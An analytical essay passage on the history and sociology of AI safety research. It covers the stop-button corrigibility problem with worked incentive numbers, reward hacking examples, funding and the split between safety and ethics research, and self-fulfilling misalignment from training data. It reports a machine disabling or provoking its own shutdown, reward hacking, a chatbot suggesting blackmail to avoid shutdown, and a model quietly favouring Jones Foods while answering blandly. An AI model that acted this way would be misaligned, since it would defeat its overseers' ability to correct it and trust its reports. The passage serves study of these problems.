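In *Intelligence Explosion*, the slides from a later talk, Selman recalled that the warnings had come from outside AI and had seemed too alarmist. Five years later, he wrote, a good fraction of AI researchers had changed their minds. He attributed the change mainly to machine perception finally beginning to work, more than to any argument about drives.

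Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* appeared in 2014, when this change was under way. It combined his two theses with the treacherous turn and the problem of choosing a machine's goals. Burden and colleagues note that Bill Gates and Elon Musk praised the book, and that the publicity may have helped attract researchers and money. The book made the worry respectable to many more people, but readers who wanted to help still needed a problem small enough to start on.

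### The shutdown problem in numbers

One research problem was how to build a machine that lets people stop it. An article in Scientific American connected this problem with Wiener by quoting his advice about putting the right purpose into a machine. It added that a robot sent to fetch coffee would have a reason to disable its off switch, since it could not fetch the coffee once it was switched off.

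In *Corrigibility* (2015), Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues called a machine "corrigible" if it cooperates when its makers try to correct it. They studied the simplest case, a machine with a stop button.

Suppose the machine scores 10 for finishing its task and 0 if someone stops it, and there is a 30% chance that its operators will press the stop button. If it leaves the button alone, its expected score is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7. If it disables the button, it loses 1 point but is sure to finish, so it scores 9. A machine that maximises its expected score will therefore disable the button.

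An obvious remedy is to give the machine points for stopping. If a stop is worth 12 points, leaving the button alone earns 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 12 = 10.6 on average. But if the machine makes sure that someone stops it, again losing 1 point to do so, it scores 11. Soares and colleagues warned that such a machine might do something harmful just to make its operators press the button.

| Value of a stop | Leave the button alone | Disable the button | Cause a stop |
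|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 9 | −1 |
| 10 | 10 | 9 | 9 |
| 12 | 10.6 | 9 | 11 |

If a stop is worth exactly as much as finishing, the machine gains nothing by interfering. In this example, any value for a stop between about 6.7 and 11.4 would work, because the machine loses a whole point by interfering. If it lost only a tenth of a point, the value would have to be between about 9.7 and 10.1. A more capable machine will probably find ways to interfere that lose it fewer points, so its designers have less room for error.

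A fixed value soon becomes wrong because a machine's prospects change as it works. Soares and colleagues therefore examined a method based on work by Stuart Armstrong, one of the paper's four authors. When someone stops the machine, it receives the score it would have expected in the cases where nobody presses the button. The machine then has no reason to give up any of its score to make a stop more or less likely, but the method creates a new problem.

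Suppose a machine scores 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If it only watches, its expected score is 5. Suppose instead that it builds an arm that presses its stop button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only on heads, so the expected score without a stop is 10. The compensation for a stop rises to 10 as well, and the machine scores 10 however the coin lands. The arm doesn't affect the coin, but the machine has an incentive to build it because doing so raises its expected score from 5 to 10. In a more serious case, a machine might take wild gambles and arrange for someone to stop it whenever it lost.

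The method also gives the machine no reason to make even a small effort to ensure that people can stop the other machines it builds. For example, a machine writing software for heavy construction equipment will leave out the code for a safe halt if including it is even slightly inconvenient.

Soares and colleagues also rejected just adding penalties for deception. They thought a machine that still had a reason to deceive people would look for methods the penalties did not cover. They compared adding penalties to fixing a toaster that burns bread by attaching a refrigerator. They found no rule that met all their requirements: the machine should stop when told to, neither prevent nor cause the order to stop, build only machines that people can stop, and otherwise do its job well.

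This negative result was progress because it gave an old worry a form that others could check. In 1970 Good had described a machine that arranges never to lose power by influencing who its operators are. Soares and colleagues could show algebraically which scoring rules would give a machine a reason to do something like that. *Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024) later used one of the failures to propose systems that aim to be shut down, so that a machine that escaped human control would turn itself off. Such a machine might also manipulate people into stopping it, but the paper concludes that this problem is not so serious.

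The model leaves out Wiener's point that an operator also needs to know when to use a switch. It does not cover who should control the switch, which matters a great deal to people who would be affected by the machine but could not stop it.

### The 2014 agenda and its theory

The shutdown problem was part of a longer list of problems. *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, formerly the Singularity Institute), set out three challenges: building a machine that reliably pursues the goals its makers give it, choosing good goals, and making sure the machine helps people correct their mistakes.

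Soares and Fallenstein thought theory had to come first and used chess to explain why. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no mechanism could play chess, because no move follows necessarily from the position on the board. In 1950 Claude Shannon described how a machine could play perfectly by searching through every possible sequence of moves. No computer can finish that search, but programmers can use Shannon's description to understand what their shortcuts are meant to approximate. Soares and Fallenstein wanted an equally clear description of what a safe superintelligence would have to do.

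Most of their topics concerned reasoning. For example, two identical programs may each have to choose whether to cooperate. Neither can affect the other, so a program using a standard method of reasoning would treat its partner's choice as fixed and betray it. But identical programs will make the same choice, and both would do better by cooperating. Another topic was how a machine could trust a more intelligent successor whose actions it could not fully predict. Soares and Fallenstein called this "Vingean reflection" after Vernor Vinge and cited his 1993 paper, so here a science fiction writer's influence on the research is explicit.

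The agenda also covered how machines might learn human values from examples, which could go wrong much as it did in Yudkowsky's smiley-face scenario. Soares and Fallenstein wanted a machine to detect what its examples had left unclear and ask about it.

A reader commenting on *MIRI's technical research agenda*, a LessWrong post, doubted that anyone could develop a useful theory of safety before building capable machines, and had found even a primitive prototype immensely valuable for thinking about the subject. This objection has mostly held up. Developers later built very capable systems by training large neural networks, without first having the kind of theory that MIRI wanted.

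MIRI dropped the word "superintelligence" from the title of a later version of its agenda, Soares and Fallenstein's *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*. Another MIRI agenda, Taylor et al. (2016), listed eight research areas for advanced machine learning systems. Many of these areas already interested other machine learning researchers.

### Five problems for a cleaning robot

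In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), Amodei, Olah and four colleagues wrote that people could discuss accidents without invoking superintelligence, and that extreme scenarios could lead to imprecise speculation. The six worked at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. They wanted problems that researchers could test on existing systems, and illustrated five of them with an imaginary office-cleaning robot.

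| Problem | How the robot could go wrong |
|---|---|
| Side effects | It knocks over a vase because this lets it clean faster |
| Reward hacking | It earns points for seeing no mess, so it closes its eyes |
| Scalable oversight | It cannot ask people about every stray object before throwing it away |
| Safe exploration | It tries a new way to mop and puts a wet mop in an electrical outlet |
| Distributional shift | It has learned to clean an office and uses dangerous methods in a factory |

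Side effects are hard to prevent because nobody can list every object a robot should leave alone. Penalising the robot for any change to the room would give it an incentive to stop people from changing things. The penalty could instead depend on how the room differs from how it would look if the robot had done nothing, but a robot that suddenly does nothing while carrying a heavy box may drop it. Penalising the robot for having the power to cause damage could also backfire, because it might smash a vase now to remove its power to break it later.

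Reward hacking has the same cause as the overproduction in Wiener's bottle factory. If designers reward a cleaning robot for using bleach, because good cleaning normally uses more of it, the robot can earn points by pouring bleach down the drain. Amodei and colleagues argued that many such cases share general causes, such as the robot's inability to see the whole office. If every case were a separate design mistake, a research field would have little to study, but a remedy for a general cause could help many designers.

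Amodei and colleagues discussed MIRI's work but called it more philosophical and less concerned with modern machine learning. The two agendas still had much in common. Both cited an experiment in which an evolutionary program was meant to design a circuit that produced a regular signal but instead made a radio that picked up signals from nearby computers. Amodei and colleagues also mentioned the shutdown problem and suggested making systems indifferent to certain facts, much as Armstrong had. Omohundro had already described a form of reward hacking in which a chess robot increases its count of wins without playing.

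MIRI's agenda gave researchers precise questions that did not depend on how a superintelligence would be built, but it offered few experiments on existing systems. *Concrete Problems* offered such experiments but set aside machines that know they are being tested. Amodei and colleagues did consider a trap that would reveal cheating, and admitted that a sufficiently capable system might recognise and avoid it. A remedy that works on a simple robot may therefore fail on a more capable one. MIRI's approach has a similar problem, since a proof about an ideal agent may not apply to a real one.

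### What happened to the problems

Researchers soon turned several of the problems into tests. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) is a set of small, simple environments in which an agent earns a visible reward. Some of the tests also measure whether the agent does what its designers wanted. Two standard learning algorithms earned high visible rewards but failed the tests in which the reward didn't match the designers' intent. This was expected, because neither algorithm could detect the mismatch. Researchers could still use the results as a baseline for new algorithms run on the same tests.

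Work on scalable oversight had the largest practical effect. In 2017 Paul Christiano, Dario Amodei and colleagues trained systems by showing people pairs of short video clips and asking which behaviour they preferred. A second program learned to predict these preferences, so people had to judge only a small fraction of what the systems did. Developers later used similar methods to train chatbots. But the method also produced a new case of reward hacking. Because people rewarded what looked right in the clips, one simulated robot learned to place its hand between the camera and an object so that it only seemed to be holding the object.

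The problems now arise in systems very different from a cleaning robot. A language model is reward hacking if it avoids a penalty for taking shortcuts by no longer mentioning them. OpenAI's escaped agents caused harm during testing, which is close to what the 2016 paper called unsafe exploration. *Concrete Problems* mostly concerns one designer and one system, so its five problems fit less well when a group causes the harm, as in the experiments where AI agents on a team each left safety checks to someone else.

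### Was the narrowing worth it?

Narrowing the worry let people find out when they were wrong. Almost any event can be made to fit Ellul's idea of technique, but Armstrong's method has definite consequences, so the coin example was enough to show a flaw in it. Small problems also let people build on one another's work, as when a new algorithm improves on an old one's score.

Engineers could also work on these problems without first agreeing about superintelligence. Someone who shared the AAAI panel's scepticism could still want a robot that does not break vases. The panel had asked for research on preventing unexpected behaviour, so the 2016 paper offered sceptics work they already considered worthwhile. Unlike Mumford's and Bostrom's writing, it also gave students problems they could start on immediately.

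The case against turning the worry into research problems starts with how researchers chose the problems. Soares and Fallenstein looked for topics that were tractable, neglected and specific to alignment. These are sensible rules for a small institute, but an important worry can be hard to state exactly. The gradual loss of human skill would have done badly on tractability, and so would the question of whether Williamson's humanoids were giving people a good life.

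Amodei and colleagues also limited their subject by defining an accident as harmful behaviour that nobody intended. If a company uses obedient machines to make its workers powerless, the machines are doing what the company wants, so this is not an accident. Wiener's gadget worshiper, who uses a machine to avoid blame, falls outside the definition for much the same reason. Amodei and colleagues listed privacy, fairness, misuse and economic policy as related subjects and said they strongly supported work on them.

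Soares and Fallenstein wrote that operators with complete control of a superintelligence would create "a moral hazard of extraordinary proportions", but they largely set aside the question of who would control it. Dividing the work this way is reasonable if other people take on that question and have some influence on what developers build. It is riskier if solving the technical part makes the machines more useful before anyone has settled who should control them.

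Both lead authors later turned to politics, Soares by calling for a treaty and Amodei by signing the July 2026 letter. Both still saw value in technical work, but they were now asking for political measures that no scoring rule could provide.

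## What the change did to the field

By the time Soares and Amodei turned to politics, the work they had helped to start had grown into a field with its own funders, training programmes and conferences. Most people call it AI safety, a name that covers alignment and efforts to test, monitor and regulate AI systems. Its members advise governments and work inside the companies that build the leading models. Ellul and Mumford had many readers but no institutions of this kind, so many fewer people earned a living working on their questions.

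### A field with its own institutions

AI safety developed largely outside universities. The AI professor David Krueger says in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* that until quite recently most academics dismissed alignment as "very fringe". Researchers therefore built substitutes for academic institutions. Nonprofits such as Redwood Research employ them, a training programme called MATS pairs newcomers with mentors, and some people publish first on LessWrong instead of waiting for a conference.

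Much of the money comes from donors linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find out how to do the most good with limited resources. The best-known funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on advanced AI. It is also the main funder of Transformer, the source of this critical account of the field.

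In "Field-Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety" (2024), Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues described these people as an epistemic community, a group with shared values and ways of producing knowledge, and asked how such a community forms and keeps going. According to an abstract on the website of CITP, Princeton's technology policy centre, they analysed four of the community's activities: online community-building through forums and career advice, AI forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions.

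Ahmed and colleagues found that these activities reinforce one another. They imagine a student who reads *Superintelligence* with a campus group, chooses a career in AI safety, joins a technology company and spends her free time reading safety papers on the community's forums. Members like her take the community's assumptions into companies, universities and policy organisations.

The study deliberately covers only one community, so it cannot show that AI safety is unusually closed. That would require a comparison with another field. Economists, for example, also train their successors, argue mostly with one another and move into government. Forecasting may be the AI safety community's most distinctive activity, because a forecast that AI will soon be very dangerous also gives people a reason to join, donate and hurry.

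The community's idea of danger has also entered company policy. *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) discusses the frameworks in which leading developers set out what they will do if a model becomes dangerously capable. Most of these frameworks cover weapons of mass destruction, hacking and loss of control. Nvidia and Cohere also include discrimination, but most developers do not, so evidence that a model treats Black users worse would not trigger any safeguard under their frameworks.

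### The gap between safety and ethics research

AI ethics is a neighbouring field that studies harms such as discrimination, loss of privacy and decisions nobody answers for, mostly in systems already in use. Its researchers, much like Weizenbaum and Winner, are interested in who builds a system and who suffers from it. People in both fields want to protect the public from AI, but the two groups seldom work together.

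Roytburg and Miller (2025) measured this separation in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*. They collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, then used keywords and a language model to pick out 6,442 on safety or ethics. About 45% of these matched only safety terms, 46% matched only ethics terms and 9.5% matched both. They then mapped which authors had written papers together, leaving out anyone with only one paper.

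Of the collaborations counted, 83.1% stayed within one field. The figure was 73.5% for safety researchers and 68.2% for ethics researchers. The overall figure is higher than both because a collaboration between the two fields counts against each of them but only once in the total. These percentages imply that out of every 1,000 collaborations, about 469 were within safety, 362 within ethics and 169 between the two. The separation is substantial, since only about half of the collaborations would have stayed within one field if these researchers had chosen partners without regard to field.

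However, the 83.1% figure assumes that everyone belongs to one field or the other. Of the 4,564 authors in the network, 51% matched both kinds of term across their papers. Roytburg and Miller appear to have left these people out or assigned each to a side. Either way, the figure is a poor guide to the researchers most likely to connect the fields.

Roytburg and Miller also argue that the connections between safety and ethics researchers depend on very few people. The best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58% of the shortest chains of co-authors between the fields. But when they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was still 52.9%. Most of this concentration therefore exists because a few people in AI research write papers with a great many others. Chains of up to five co-authorships connect only 16.9% of safety and ethics researchers to each other, compared with 21.5%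 when the labels are random, which is better evidence of distance between the fields.

Both sides have reasons for keeping apart. Some ethics researchers argue that speculation about extinction takes money and attention from people whom AI is already harming. Some engineers reply that a demand for justice or inclusion is too vague to build into a model. Research habits also keep them apart. In *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 researchers and found that those in technical areas collaborated across disciplines the least. They recruited mainly through a conference that tries to bring the fields together, so the gap elsewhere may be larger. One of their interviewees said that even there "the safety groups have money and presence".

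The fields also rely on different evidence. Silva and Oduro used language models to classify the abstracts of 69,290 papers from ten conferences. Safety papers rose from 0.5% of the total in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025, when they overtook ethics papers, which made up 6.0%.

| What the papers use or mention | Safety papers | Ethics papers |
|---|---|---|
| Automated measurements | 93.8% | 68.5% |
| A model's internal workings | 37.6% | 2.2% |
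| Studies of people | 1.1% | 10.5% |
| Evidence from systems in use | 0.8% | 4.8% |
| Harm to people or social groups | 11.3% | 77.8% |

Some of this contrast comes from their definitions, which classify most work on bias in language models as ethics. Abstracts also leave out much of what a paper contains. But the near absence of studies of people is a serious gap for anyone worried about dependence or gradual disempowerment, because measuring a model alone can't show whether people are losing skills or influence.

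A low rate of joint authorship is not necessarily bad. Heart surgeons and epidemiologists can save lives without writing papers together, as long as each group reads the other's findings. Roytburg and Miller studied only who wrote with whom, so they could not tell how much the two fields read each other's work. The separation matters more when governments deciding which harms to regulate ask only one group for advice.

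### Defining safety by catastrophe

Part of the disagreement is about the meaning of "safety". Wang (2024), in *Contesting AI Safety*, compares two American documents. The White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights included discrimination among the harms that safe systems should avoid. California's bill SB 1047 was mainly about models that could cause mass casualties or great financial damage. A system could meet either standard and fail the other. Wang traces the Californian approach back to Wiener's 1960 paper, although the White House's approach has more in common with Wiener's earlier concern about how people use machines against one another.

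Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue in *What Is AI Safety?* for the broader meaning, which includes all research that aims to prevent or reduce any kind of harm from AI systems. They think many researchers would agree if asked, but that in practice these researchers often treat the field as the study of catastrophes that future systems might cause.

This narrower definition separates problems that have the same cause. A language model can produce hate speech for much the same reason it can produce bomb-making instructions, because its training data contained both. The definition also makes membership of the field depend on how researchers present their work. Two researchers might run similar experiments on a current model, but only the one who adds an argument about future superintelligence would be doing AI safety, and the people who add that argument mostly believe it already.

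Of the 2,182 safety papers that Silva and Oduro counted, only 28 were mainly about controlling AI systems, scheming and deception, tests for dangerous abilities, or biological risk. Most were about how models work inside, how to provoke them into misbehaving, or how to train them to behave well. Many of the researchers may have been thinking of future catastrophes, but their work applies just as well to ordinary harms.

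Harding and Kirk-Giannini also argue, on practical grounds, that a research community should do better if it judges each project by how much harm it is likely to prevent than if it sets some harms aside in advance. They consider the objection that work on catastrophes would then lose out, and answer that it would lose only its automatic priority and would still come first wherever it prevented more harm.

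This answer assumes that people can compare the projects fairly. A researcher who finds bias in hiring software can show results within a year, but nobody can observe how much a paper on the shutdown problem reduced the chance of a disaster that hasn't happened. If both kinds of work competed for the same money, the one with visible results might get it even if the other mattered more. That is a good reason to reserve some funding for catastrophic risks, but not to deny that other harms are safety problems.

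Even the broader definition leaves out some of the oldest questions. Harding and Kirk-Giannini point out that research on power and legitimacy is not naturally described as harm reduction. If machines governed people kindly and competently, it might be hard to identify any harm, but people would still have lost the power to choose another government. The future Butler described, in which people live like contented domestic animals, would easily pass a safety test based only on harm.

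### Reliable models and safe systems

Roel Dobbe of Delft University of Technology complains instead that researchers are looking for safety in the wrong place. His paper *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) responds to the *International AI Safety Report*, which 96 experts wrote for a summit in Paris. He draws on system safety, the engineering discipline that looks for the causes of accidents in whole systems, including managers, operators and regulations as well as equipment.

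He argues that AI researchers confuse safety with reliability, a mistake that Nancy Leveson, a pioneer of system safety, had found in many other industries. A facial recognition program can identify people with perfect reliability and still do harm if its owners use it to persecute a minority. Weather forecasts for aircraft are sometimes wrong, but flying remains safe because crews receive fresh measurements and train for sudden changes.

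Dobbe argues that training a model to refuse dangerous requests may make it more reliable, but that nobody can call it safe without knowing where and how people will use it. Since people could use a general-purpose model almost anywhere, he considers "safe general-purpose AI" a contradiction in terms. For work where mistakes could be deadly, he thinks a simpler system often makes more sense.

Dobbe also objects to calling harm "unintended" when a model fails in a way its developer could have foreseen. Ordinary users can't be expected to notice such faults, so he wants developers to take responsibility for preventing them. The definition of an accident in "Concrete Problems" also depends on intention and leaves open who should have prevented the harm.

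Harding and Kirk-Giannini reply that engineering would also be too narrow a basis for the field. It would exclude Bostrom's theoretical work and proposals to license powerful models, neither of which uses engineering methods. They add that traditional safety engineering has no counterpart to a machine that pursues its own goals. Such a machine might try to mislead people, which would make its errors harder for them to allow for than those in a weather forecast used by a flight crew.

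Working on models is also practical, because a developer cannot visit every hospital and office that uses its system, but an improvement to the model reaches all of them. The experiments on teams of AI agents support Dobbe, though, since the best remedy changed how the team was organised, not the underlying model. He also concedes that the *International AI Safety Report* recognises the need for system safety, so the field may be less stuck than his title suggests.

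### The claim of descent from eugenics

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres criticise the field's origins much more harshly. In a 2024 paper summarised by Silva and Oduro, they trace the field to eugenics, the movement to improve humanity by controlling who has children. They group several later movements under the name TESCREAL, from the initials of transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, Rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Singularitarians want to bring about the singularity, and cosmists hope that intelligence will spread through the universe. Rationalism here means the community around LessWrong, and longtermism is the view that protecting the very distant future is a leading moral priority.

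According to Gebru and Torres, these movements inherited the eugenicists' belief in ranking people by intelligence and replaced selective breeding with technology. The biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957, was a leading British eugenicist. Gebru and Torres also argue that the movements depend on a promise of utopia and a threat of apocalypse, and that the threat makes members want to build superintelligence first rather than deterring them from building it.

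The links among the later movements are well documented, and several of their leading figures subscribed to the Extropian list. It is much harder to show that eugenic ideas explain what safety researchers do today.

Silva and Oduro tried to test a similar idea. They build on the theorist Sylvia Wynter, who argues that modern Western thought treats the prosperous white man as representative of all humanity. If safety researchers do the same, their papers should rarely discuss harm to Black people. Only 8 of the 2,182 safety papers mentioned race, and none named Black communities. Among 254 papers about race in both fields, only three described racial harm in safety terms. Even researchers who found that filters for toxic language harmed speakers of African American English presented this as an ethics problem.

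Specialisation could also explain these numbers. If people who study race publish mainly as ethics researchers, safety papers will rarely mention it, whatever safety researchers believe about human worth. To tell the two explanations apart, someone would need to look at how funders and reviewers treat safety proposals that address race.

Grba (2025), in *Insidious Imaginaries*, criticises the ideas more directly. Bostrom's definition of existential risk covers any permanent failure to reach humanity's potential, and he connects that potential with advanced technology. Grba points out that a fair and sustainable society without major technological progress could therefore belong in the same category as nuclear destruction. Readers can judge this criticism from Bostrom's definition, without knowing about his predecessors.

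The main objection to Gebru and Torres is that an idea's origins do not settle whether it is true. Francis Galton coined the word "eugenics" and developed correlation, which scientists of every political opinion still use. Likewise, the calculations that show why a machine might disable its stop button are equally valid whoever did them first. Origins matter more when people must rely on someone's judgement, for example about which risks deserve money or how much an unborn person's life should count. A history of ranking people is a good reason to examine such judgements closely, but it does not prove them wrong.

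### People who feared AI and set out to build it

People persuaded of the danger also helped to create the companies that now build the most powerful systems. The evidence is thinnest for DeepMind, which opened in London in 2010. Transformer reports that people hoping to build highly intelligent machines for humanity's benefit joined DeepMind in the early 2010s because it offered more money, time and prestige for work on alignment than universities did. This shows that such concerns helped DeepMind attract staff, but not that they led to its founding.

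There is much more evidence about OpenAI, because Elon Musk, one of its founders, sued the company and the case reached a jury in 2026. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that documents submitted before the trial show Musk and Sam Altman agreed in 2015 to build AI more safely and responsibly than Google and Facebook. Musk testified that Google had all the money, computers and talent at the time, with "no counterbalance".

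The old argument about succession also came up. Musk told the jury that AI "could kill us all", according to Fortune (2026), and traced OpenAI's origin to an insult from Larry Page, a co-founder of Google. Page had called him a "specieist", apparently for taking humanity's side against machines. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* also credits Bostrom's *Superintelligence* with partly motivating OpenAI's founding.

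OpenAI's founders were worried about powerful people as well as powerful machines. Altman testified that they thought no single person should control artificial general intelligence, a machine with roughly human abilities in every area, as OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026) reports. Musk had given $38 million and wanted control of the planned for-profit company, but the others opposed giving it to him. SecurityWeek notes that each side accused the other of seeking control. The founders' worry resembles Wiener's fear of a small group governing with machines, but they responded by forming a rival group.

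In Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026), Altman defends OpenAI's move to a for-profit structure as the only way to raise enough money. If he is right, the fear of machine dominance led understandably to commerce. The founders thought they could influence the most powerful AI systems only by building one, which cost more than donors would give, so they turned to investors who expected a return.

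Both men had good reason to present their motives favorably in court, so the documents from 2015 are better evidence than their testimony. The jury sided with OpenAI, and Musk said he would appeal, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026). The verdict does not settle whether founding OpenAI made the world safer, because the judge had told the lawyers, "This is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence".

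Anthropic has the closest connection to the field. Dario Amodei, a lead author of "Concrete Problems", founded it in 2021 with other former OpenAI employees, who promised to be more careful than their rivals. Two of the safety movement's most influential donors, Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, were early investors, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*. Moskovitz also funds Coefficient Giving, so his money has helped to pay for both an AI company and many of the researchers who might need to criticise it.

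Daniel Filan, a researcher at the evaluation group METR, said that if people worried about climate change had founded the three biggest oil companies, you might think something was going wrong. The founders of the AI companies could reply that Google would have gone ahead without them. That may be true, but the added competition may still have made everyone hurry.

### Do warnings work as marketing?

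Some critics say that AI companies warn of catastrophe because it is good for business. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, compares these companies to cigarette makers. In 1953, tobacco executives decided to answer evidence of harm by calling for more research. He argues that AI executives instead talk about enormous future dangers, which makes present harms look minor and suggests that only their companies can control such powerful systems.

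Kayser-Bril's main evidence is the timing of the warnings. In spring 2023, while the European Union was negotiating its AI Act, executives signed public warnings about loss of control and extinction. By September, European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen was repeating one of these warnings and praising the American companies' voluntary rules. Kayser-Bril thinks executives more likely recognised a useful story than agreed on a secret plan.

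Companies did not invent the fear to sell products. Musk and Altman discussed it in 2015, when OpenAI had nothing to sell, and by then Yudkowsky and Bostrom had been writing about it for more than a decade. Gleiberman's charge that transhumanists rebranded themselves is about this earlier period and a different group.

It is much more plausible that companies benefit from a fear they sincerely hold. Former OpenAI employees told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff searched research papers for unflattering implications, and that claims about AI's promise were held to a much lower standard than claims about its drawbacks. A company that saw every warning as free advertising would be unlikely to do this. But a vague warning about future superintelligence can make a company look important in a way that a paper about a fault in its current product cannot. The employees' accounts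 therefore fit Kayser-Bril's narrower claim that talk of future danger draws attention away from present harm.

Political spending is evidence that safety advocates' warnings do not help the whole AI industry. Groups backed by Meta, OpenAI and others have attacked the advocates as "doomers" who obstruct American progress. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee and critic of the company, denies that advocates are trying to help the labs, but he thinks many are "too cozy" with the labs and too reluctant to propose measures that would really hurt them.

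### Insularity and the turn to a mass audience

Many safety researchers share funders, offices, friends and partners in a few neighbourhoods of London and the San Francisco Bay Area, and Transformer argues that their ideas get too little scrutiny as a result. It cites a paper which warns that research on scheming by AI systems could repeat the mistakes of scientists who tried to teach apes language in the 1970s. Researchers who expect to find a mind may read too much into ambiguous behaviour.

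Insiders have a reasonable defence for relying on friends to review their work. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, says that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which is a very long time in AI. Reviewers are also overworked, and some pass the job to chatbots. But slow reviewing is a reason to look for quicker critics outside their circle of friends.

For years the field also deliberately avoided public attention. Donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars persuading elite institutions to take the danger seriously, partly because they feared wider attention might start a race to build superintelligence. This fear was reasonable, given how *Superintelligence* had helped OpenAI.

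By 2026 many advocates had changed their minds. Yudkowsky and Soares met Senator Bernie Sanders in February, and Soares spoke at a street protest in San Francisco in March. In Berkeley, an eight-week fellowship paid experienced video makers on condition that 60% of their output was about AI's effects on society. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that videos on the British nonprofit ControlAI's own channel drew about 8,000 views in total in 2025 and 2026, while one paid collaboration with a YouTube creator drew 1.6 million.

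The new audience has its own worries. In research by the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing specialists, people ranked extinction last among their concerns about AI, behind losing jobs and damage to human relationships. Some campaigners therefore want to talk about work, children and data centres first. The commentator Anton Leicht objects, in Transformer's article on "normies", that a movement campaigning on every concern about AI would end up dropping extinction, and that a badly run one could waste the experts' credibility. Blocking a data centre might also satisfy people who live nearby without making any AI model safer.

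Alex McCoy, an organiser at the advocacy group Humans First, answers that Congress will pass laws about AI anyway, and that only organised groups will influence them. He blames lost jobs, surveillance and extinction risk on the same unaccountable investors and executives. His view is closer to Mumford's megamachine than to Bostrom's paperclips. Part of the movement is returning to a framing that its researchers had set aside, in order to win a large following.

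A mass audience also rewards drama. Drew Spartz made a video about an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot suggested blackmail to avoid being shut down. Few people watched it until he changed "blackmail" in the title to "murder", based on a detail from the same research. The video then reached 10 million views. He has since turned to stories about how AI might take over the world, the kind of vivid fiction that Yudkowsky warned against in 2007.

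Some people worry that frightening messages will lead to violence. In April 2026 someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's house. The man police arrested had reportedly posted as "Butlerian Jihadist", a name taken from the crusade in *Dune*, in an online chat run by the campaign group PauseAI. PauseAI condemned the attack. An OpenAI executive blamed the rhetoric of "doomers", while Transformer argues that organised politics gives angry people a better outlet. One attack is too little evidence to show which is right.

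### What another framing might have produced

Nobody can know how the field would look if a different framing had attracted donors and students. If system safety engineers had led the field, companies might now face licensing and accident investigations, but researchers might have no theory of why a machine would resist being switched off. If Winner's questions had come first, hospitals and ministries might regularly switch off their AI systems as a trial. Both approaches might also have attracted too little money to have much effect.

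AI ethics began with harm to people instead of a machine with the wrong objective, yet more than two thirds of its papers also rely on automated measurements, and only about a tenth include studies of people. This is a small clue to why researchers favor such measurements. Conferences and supervisors that reward quick, measurable results probably push researchers toward them, whatever they set out to study. One doctoral student Bo and colleagues interviewed wanted to study AI's effects on society but had a supervisor who cared about benchmarks. The student planned to "shoehorn in" the important questions while making the work look like an ordinary AI doctorate.

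## When stories about machine takeover become training data

Novelists, critics and safety researchers have written a great deal about machines that turn against people, and language models learn from much of it. A model trained on many stories in which an AI system deceives its makers might deceive its own makers once a developer tells it that it is an AI system. Alexander Turner of Google DeepMind, writing as TurnTrout, called this "self-fulfilling misalignment" in *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models* (2025).

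Yudkowsky had warned against treating fiction as evidence about AI, but a story that is useless as a forecast can still influence a model trained on it.

The hypothesis has four premises. First, the training data must contain this kind of text, which researchers can check by searching the data. Second, models must apply what they learn about fictional machines to themselves. Researchers can test this by changing what the documents say about AI and seeing whether the model changes too. Third, the effect must survive the later training that turns a predictor of text into a helpful assistant, so researchers also need to test the finished model. Fourth, the effect must change what a model does when it can send emails or run programs, not just which answer it picks in a quiz.

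### From the story to the model

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) built a filter to remove general discussion of AI and unfavourable mentions of intelligent non-human beings, such as HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. It flagged 9.3% of the web text they used. That text certainly includes takeover stories, but they probably make up a much smaller share, since the filter also caught ordinary discussion of AI.

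Models can also apply descriptions to themselves. Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem* describes a model trained on sentences saying that a chatbot called Pangolin answers in German and that a company called Latent AI makes Pangolin. When told that it was Latent's AI, the model answered in German. *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, a preliminary study by Hu, Wright and colleagues, found a similar effect. Training a model on documents that discussed whether Anthropic's model Claude cheats to earn reward, but did not demonstrate any cheating, could make the model more or less likely to cheat.

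Anthropic described an accidental case in its 2025 safety report on Claude Opus 4. In an earlier experiment, researchers had put Claude in a fictional situation in which a chicken company, Jones Foods, had influenced its training. They published about 150,000 transcripts, which ended up in the new model's training data without the instructions that explained the fiction. An early version of the model then sometimes treated the story as fact. When a tester asked how it was, it reasoned that it had to put Jones Foods' interests first, then replied that it was doing well.

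This is strong evidence that a model can absorb a fictional account of itself. It is weaker evidence that novels have this effect, because there were a great many transcripts and their distinctive format was similar to one used in Claude's later training. Anthropic also ran some small experiments and concluded that the transcripts were very unlikely to have affected the model's behaviour more broadly.

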